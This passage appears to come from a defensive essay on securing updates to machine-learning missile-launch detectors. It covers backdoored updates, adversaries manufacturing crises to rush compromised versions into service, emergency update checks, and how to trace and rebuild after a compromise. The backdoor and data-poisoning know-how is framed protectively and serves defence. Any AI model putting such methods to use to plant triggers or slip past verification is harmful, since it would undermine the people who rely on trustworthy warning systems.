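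New missiles are the strongest reason to update a detector. Suppose the old version catches 60 per cent of a new missile's launches, a soundly updated version would catch 95 per cent, and a compromised one would catch none. The updated version would then catch more launches on average if the chance of a compromise were below about 37 per cent.

That calculation treats the compromise and the attack as unrelated, but a country that has planted a backdoor may be more likely to attack, which would make the update more likely to fail when it is most needed. The calculation also averages across missile types. If both versions catch 99 per cent of familiar missiles, replacing the old one adds risk for those missiles without any benefit. It would be better to let the old version keep reporting launches and the new one only add reports. A backdoor in the update could then hide only the missiles that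 the old version already missed, though false warnings would increase.

### Updates in a crisis

The pressure to skip checks is greatest in an emergency. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers began changing its web firewall gradually, as they should have. When they found that an internal testing tool did not support the change, they turned the tool off because it seemed to have no effect on customers.

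The engineers had taken precautions with the first change, which looked risky. They took none with the second, which looked harmless, and released it through a system that updated the whole network at once. According to Cyber Daily, the second change triggered a bug in older software, and the company reversed it 25 minutes after the outage began. According to Cloudflare, the failure affected 28 per cent of the applications behind its network.

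An adversary that had already compromised a warning system's next update could create an emergency to get it into service sooner, for example by revealing a flaw in the current version or flying an unfamiliar missile. Operators should therefore decide in peacetime which checks nobody may skip.

Many checks are quick enough to keep during an emergency update. Verifying hashes and signatures takes minutes, and a second party could repeat a small detector's training within a day. If the update adds only ten launches, two analysts can compare them with the original recordings in an hour or two. Engineers can also replay the last quarter's readings through the new version much faster than they first arrived. But a replay does not test the live connections or replace months of independent verification.

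An emergency version should have less authority than an ordinary one because it has had fewer checks. Operators could keep the old version in service, allow the new one only to add reports, and mark those reports as unconfirmed until a radar or another satellite detects the missile. The emergency version should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that it does not become permanent.

Extra reports are also dangerous in a crisis, when leaders may be more likely to believe a false warning. It will often be safest to leave the detector alone and tell operators which missile it may miss. If that isn't enough, engineers could add a short hand-written rule for the new missile, and two people could read and test the rule before it entered service.

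### Finding a version to trust

When investigators discover a compromised version, they have to find out when the compromise began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. The last trustworthy version is the latest one whose data, code, libraries and starting weights all date from before the intrusion. Signed provenance records let investigators search for that version, as long as the intruder did not control the computers that signed them. The XZ Utils attacker spent about two years gaining trust. A detector updated quarterly would go through eight updates in that time, so operators should keep old versions and their training materials for several years.

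If investigators recover the trigger, they can run every stored version of the detector on recordings with and without the trigger. The intrusion must have begun by the date of the earliest version that responds. Versions before that one could still contain a backdoor with a different trigger.

How much the engineers have to rebuild depends on what the adversary corrupted.

| Corrupted part | What engineers can keep | What they have to do again |
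|---|---|---|
| The finished weights only | Data, code, libraries and clean starting weights | Repeat the recorded training run |
| Some records or labels | Code, libraries and unaffected records | Correct the data, then train from new random weights |
| A training library or compiler | Original recordings and verified labels | Replace the software and retrain from new random weights |
| The archive and its logs, or an unknown part | Original recordings stored elsewhere | Replace the software, relabel the data and retrain |

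Engineers should retrain from random weights whenever they cannot show that the old weights are clean. Training a small detector might take only hours, but relabelling a million records would take about 2,800 hours of work. Analysts could start with the records that match independently confirmed launches, so that a basic detector is ready before they finish the rest.

In the meantime, operators would use the last trustworthy version, together with a list of the missile types it has not learned. They could assign more analysts to examine satellite tracks directly and rely more on the radars. If no version is trustworthy, they will need a detector based on hand-written rules. It would probably produce more false reports and miss some newer missiles, but engineers could read its code and compare it with a copy stored off the network. Somebody has to keep that detector compatible with current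 satellites, and operators have to practise with it so that they know before a crisis how often it is wrong.
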